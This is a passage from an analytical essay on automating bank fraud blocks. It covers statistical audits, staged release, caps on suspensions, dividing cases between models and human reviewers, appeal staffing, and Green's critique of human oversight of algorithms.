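where α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the accepted risk of approving an action whose error rate is higher. With both at 5%, the bank needs 59 checked blocks without a mistake. Deng requires more evidence than this because the method tests many score thresholds over many periods, and each test is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck.

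Deng simulated such audits on public data about online purchases, card payments and cryptocurrency transactions. If error rates did not drift over time, software could handle between 67% and 84% of cases on average, almost all of them by automatic approval. Automatic blocking required at least 95% of blocks to be correct, and only the cryptocurrency data supported any. A bank may therefore have enough evidence to automate approvals long before it can justify automatic blocking.

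The checks also take up time that automation is meant to save. For online purchases, staff reviewed 23% of all cases when they checked 10% of those handled by software. Checking only 5% raised the total to 27%, because the evidence supported less automation, while checking 30% raised it to 38%. For card payments, staff reviewed 46% of cases on average, but in at least one period in 20 they had to review all of them.

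Old evidence is also a problem because thieves change their methods and reports of fraud arrive late. Deng proves that past checks cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. When Deng allowed for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a day in the error rate on online purchases, the share of purchases that software could handle fell from 84% to 5%.

Staged release limits the harm from faults that a trial run misses. Suppose a fault makes a new model wrongly block 2% of customers. A bank with 10 million customers would block 200,000 of them if it released the model to everyone. If it started with a random 1% of customers, it would block 2,000, which should be enough for staff to notice. But staff could miss a fault that affects one customer in 50,000, because it would affect only about two people in the first group, and there is a 14% chance that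 it would affect none. The first group should be random, because a bank that starts with its own employees will learn little about customers with irregular incomes.

A cap stops automatic suspensions when their number jumps. If a bank suspends 400 accounts a day on average and the cases are independent, the standard deviation is 20, so chance alone would almost never push the total above 500. Real totals vary more because of weekends and waves of fraud, so the bank should set the cap from its own records. In the earlier example of a supplier's fault that locked out 2,000 employees, a cap of 50 would have kept 1,950 of them working.

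Once the cap is reached, the software should switch to a milder action and alert a person. If it only stopped blocking accounts, a criminal could trigger hundreds of suspensions to exhaust the cap and then steal from other accounts. Separate caps for each rule or model would help, since a fault in one would not disable the others. But a cap won't catch a rule that wrongly blocks 20 extra customers a day, or 7,300 a year. None of the banks described so far has disclosed using such a cap.

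### Dividing cases between a model and its reviewers

Reviewers differ in skill and can handle only so many cases a day. Research on "learning to defer" studies how best to divide cases between a model and people. The problem is harder when each person's time is limited. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Ana takes the first case because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.8.

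Real data for testing such methods are scarce, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset built from one million synthetic bank account applications, which are based on anonymised real ones. It includes 50 simulated analysts whose mistakes depend on the details of each application. Some follow the model's score closely, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take per batch, and in some tests half the analysts are absent.

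In tests, the simplest method rejected the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they had no time left, and accepted the rest. Two other methods predicted each analyst's mistakes and used the predictions to assign cases. The aim was to minimise the weighted total of errors, with a missed fraud counting about 19 times as much as a wrongly rejected application.

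In a typical test, the cost was 918 for the model alone, 753 with random assignment and 780 with either of the more elaborate methods. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' mistakes well. One of the elaborate methods did better when all the analysts behaved more simply. It was also slightly fairer between age groups in most tests, so the method with the lowest cost was not the fairest.

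In a later paper, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, improved the method. It estimates P(i, a), the probability that decision-maker a, either an analyst or the model, will be right about case i. During training, it gives more weight to examples on which a mistake would cost more. It then divides each batch so as to

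maximise Σ P(i, a) × A(i, a)

where A(i, a) is 1 if case i goes to decision-maker a and 0 otherwise. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst must receive the number of cases set for them in that batch. The bank can also treat that number as a maximum. It can change these numbers every day without retraining the model, for example when somebody is ill.

Alves and colleagues split the alerts about equally among nine simulated analysts and the model. They tested six combinations of alert volume and error costs, with 25 variations of each. Their method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, close to its advantage over an earlier assignment method. Compared with random assignment, it saved about 1% to 19%. It was clearly better in five of the six combinations, but the result was inconclusive in the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an applicant cost least.

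These savings do not show how much a bank would gain with real analysts, and the FiFAR paper warns that simulated analysts cannot replace them. The experiment also gave the model a fixed tenth of the alerts, although software could handle far more, so it did not test how many cases people should see. The best analyst may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

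Later methods no longer require the bank to know in advance how good its reviewers are. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns reviewers' abilities as it assigns work, within long-term limits on each person's load. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds queues and feedback that arrives late and only from the cases the system sends to people.

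Review can also make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, simulated reviewers of varying accuracy. The model was right on 93% of the cases it passed to people, so reviewers had to be more accurate than that to improve results. Even with perfect reviewers, review cost slightly more than it saved when missed cases cost little. A bank should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive, which could be very different from their average accuracy on all cases.

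### Auditing closed alerts

However a bank divides the work, reviewers will miss an attack if the software closes the alert by mistake, so the bank also needs to check a random sample of closed alerts.

Suppose analysts check 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks. If a share m of all closed alerts were attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when m is about 0.1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. But if the software closed 10 million alerts, it could still have missed up to about 10,000 attacks, and the bank could not tell from the audit whether the true number was zero or several thousand.

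At 20 minutes an alert, the audit takes 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 analysts. Lowering the upper limit on missed attacks from 10,000 to 100 would take 100,000 hours, because analysts would have to check about 300,000 alerts and find no attacks. If the original audit found one attack, the best estimate would be about 3,300 missed attacks, and the upper limit would rise to about 16,000. Analysts can therefore use an audit of practical size to detect a badly failing filter, but not to prove that a good filter misses almost nothing.

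The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 20,000. Since people miss more threats when threats are rare, the bank should test its auditors by mixing in known attacks. If they find 40 of 50, it can estimate that they catch about 80% of similar attacks. The bank should also hide the software's verdict so that auditors don't simply agree with it.

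The bank will probably find more misses if it checks extra alerts that the model closed by a narrow margin. It must then give those alerts less weight in the overall result, or the hardest cases will make the filter look worse than it is.

### Letting some flagged payments through

Blocked payments are harder to audit because, as Zeimarani and colleagues note, nobody sees whether a blocked one would have turned out to be fraud. A scam victim may confirm the payment, so asking the customer doesn't always settle it. Appeals don't give a reliable error rate either, because many innocent customers never appeal.

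A bank can estimate how many flagged payments are legitimate by releasing a few at random and checking for fraud later. Suppose it flags 100,000 payments in a month, releases 500 of them and finds that 350 are legitimate. It can estimate that 70% of all flagged payments are legitimate, give or take four percentage points. If it handled 50 million legitimate payments that month, its false-positive rate is about 70,000 in 50 million, or 0.14%. The results may take months, since customers need time to report fraud. In Brazil, for example, they have 80 days to contest a Pix transfer. Some victims never report the fraud, so some payments counted as legitimate may be fraudulent.

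The sample of payments that staff release has to be random. If they release only the ones that look safest, the bank learns nothing about the rest.

The ethical objection is that the bank knowingly exposes customers to theft to improve its model. Those customers have not agreed to it, and warning them beforehand would spoil the test. In the example, 150 payments go to criminals. A refund would reimburse the victims, but it would not undo their distress or recover the money from the thieves.

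Customers whom the bank wrongly blocks have not agreed to that either, and the bank cannot reduce this harm without measuring it. The cost of releasing a payment also depends on its score. With the earlier costs of 50 for a wrong block and 2,000 for a missed theft, a payment exactly at the 1-in-41 threshold has an expected cost of about 49 whether the bank blocks or releases it, so choosing at random adds nothing to the expected cost. Releasing a payment with a 50% chance of fraud costs 975 more on average than blocking it.

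A bank could therefore defend random releases near the threshold if it limited them to small payments, excluded customers it knew to be vulnerable and refunded every loss immediately. The results would then apply only to payments of that kind. For payments that are probably fraudulent, the bank should instead investigate a random sample thoroughly, even though the investigators will sometimes be wrong. It may also be illegal to release a payment that the bank suspects is part of money laundering. Deng avoided the ethical problem by using public datasets that already recorded which transactions were fraudulent, but a bank testing live payments could not avoid it.

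### Staffing appeals

Larger companies review a smaller share of their transactions, according to Stripe's own report on online fraud. A bank that blocks 50,000 customers a month and spends 30 minutes on each case needs 25,000 hours a month to review every case, or about 156 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the customers who appeal takes much less staff time.

Suppose 5% of the blocks are wrong and 40% of the wrongly blocked customers appeal. Their 1,000 appeals take 500 hours, but the other 1,500 errors stay unseen. Customers whom the bank was right to block can appeal too. If 10% of them do, they make up most of the work:

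| | Blocks | Appeals | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct blocks | 47,500 | 4,750 | 2,375 |
| Total | 50,000 | 5,750 | 2,875 |

The bank now needs 18 reviewers, and about one appeal in six is justified. If reviewers recognised only half of the mistakes, as the analysts in Bono's email trial did, 2,000 innocent customers would stay blocked. If the bank counted only successful appeals as errors, it would report an error rate of at most 2% when the true rate was 5%.

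The bank can estimate how many wrongful blocks go unappealed by reviewing a random sample of the 44,250 customers who did not appeal. About 3.4% of them are innocent. Reviewing a sample of 500 would take 250 hours and turn up about 17 mistakes. The bank could then estimate that between about 800 and 2,200 wrongly blocked customers had not appealed. It could also telephone the 17 to learn whether they had found the form too difficult or had never understood that they could appeal.

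Appeals can also lead reviewers to customers who never complained. If one faulty rule blocks ten customers and each has a 40% chance of appealing, the chance of at least one appeal is over 99%. A reviewer who finds the faulty rule can unblock all ten if she can search for similar cases and has the authority to act on them.

A bank with only enough reviewers for an average month cannot reliably meet its appeal deadlines when appeals surge. Suppose a bank has 10% more reviewers than it usually needs, and a faulty model wrongly blocks an extra 5,000 customers. If 40% appeal, they add 1,000 hours of work. The spare reviewers provide about 290 hours a month, so clearing the backlog takes about three and a half months. The bank therefore needs extra reviewers on call, or a rule that automatically replaces a block with a milder restriction when the deadline passes.

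Banks in Brazil can mark a customer as suspected of fraud, and the mark lasts five years. In September 2026, Brazil introduced a deadline for appeals against these marks. Zeimarani and colleagues report that the customer can contest the mark and must get a decision within seven days. Someone whose rent is due the day they appeal needs help sooner.

Reviewers should start with customers who have no money outside the blocked account. The bank usually cannot see accounts at other banks, so it has to ask. Some people will exaggerate and thieves will lie, but the answer should affect only a customer's place in the queue, not the outcome of the review. Even before the review, the bank could let rent and bill payments continue to recipients the customer has paid for years. These payments would be of little use to a thief who had broken into the account, but allowing them would be less suitable if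 the bank suspected that the account was being used to launder money.

**Independence and power to reverse.** The person who hears an appeal should not have confirmed the block or designed the rule behind it. The studies of reviewers suggest that she should form her own view before seeing the model's score, and that the bank should not reward her for speed or make a block harder to lift than to keep. She also needs the authority to restore the account herself, because otherwise the customer has to wait for someone else to do it.

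### Green's objection and a statistical reply

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human review may protect a bad system more than it protects the people affected. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

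Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence doesn't support this assumption. People often accept an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. In London, police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. He also sees a basic difficulty in asking people to correct software that an organisation adopted because it outperforms them.

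From this he concludes that requiring review gives false reassurance. An organisation can praise the algorithm's accuracy and, when somebody questions it, point to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, although managers chose the system and set the working conditions. A right to human review on request is also weak because those affected must ask for it after the harm has happened, and many don't know how.

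The appeals calculation supports this last point, since 1,500 of the 2,500 wrongly blocked customers never appeal. Much of Green's other evidence concerns people who second-guess a prediction using roughly the same information as the algorithm. A customer who appeals can provide new facts, such as the builder's invoice or the receipt for her new telephone. A reviewer can understand an invoice without being better than the model at predicting fraud. Green also acknowledges a study of a child-welfare screening tool in which staff corrected many of the algorithm's errors. His argument is therefore stronger against having a clerk confirm scores than against an appeal in which the customer takes part.

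Green does not want to leave decisions to software alone. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. For a bank, a regulator could review the justification and give the approval. The regulator could approve which actions the software may take and how many mistakes it may make, since approving every new fraud rule would take too long.

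Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, then compare those decisions with the machine's. They argue that this would allow agencies, courts and the public to find and correct errors. Because the agency chooses the cases at random, the sample includes people who would never have appealed.

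Each month, a bank could have staff decide whether to block 500 flagged accounts without seeing the software's score, and hold the suspicious payments until they decided. If the software would have blocked all 500 but staff blocked only 400, the bank would have 100 disagreements to investigate. Staff could be wrong about some of them, so the bank would need further evidence, such as later reports of fraud.

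The method also costs much less than giving everyone the right to refuse automated review. *Spectrum AI* warns that such a right can backfire if it covers even simple tasks, such as checking forms for blank entries, because an agency would have to run two parallel systems if many people opted out.

Sampling addresses Green's complaint that nobody has tested the oversight, but measuring errors does not correct them. A bank could find that 5% of its freezes were wrong and carry on as before. To prevent that, it could commit to replacing automatic freezes with holds whenever the sample showed an error rate above a published limit. A regulator could then check the samples and make sure the bank had kept its commitment.
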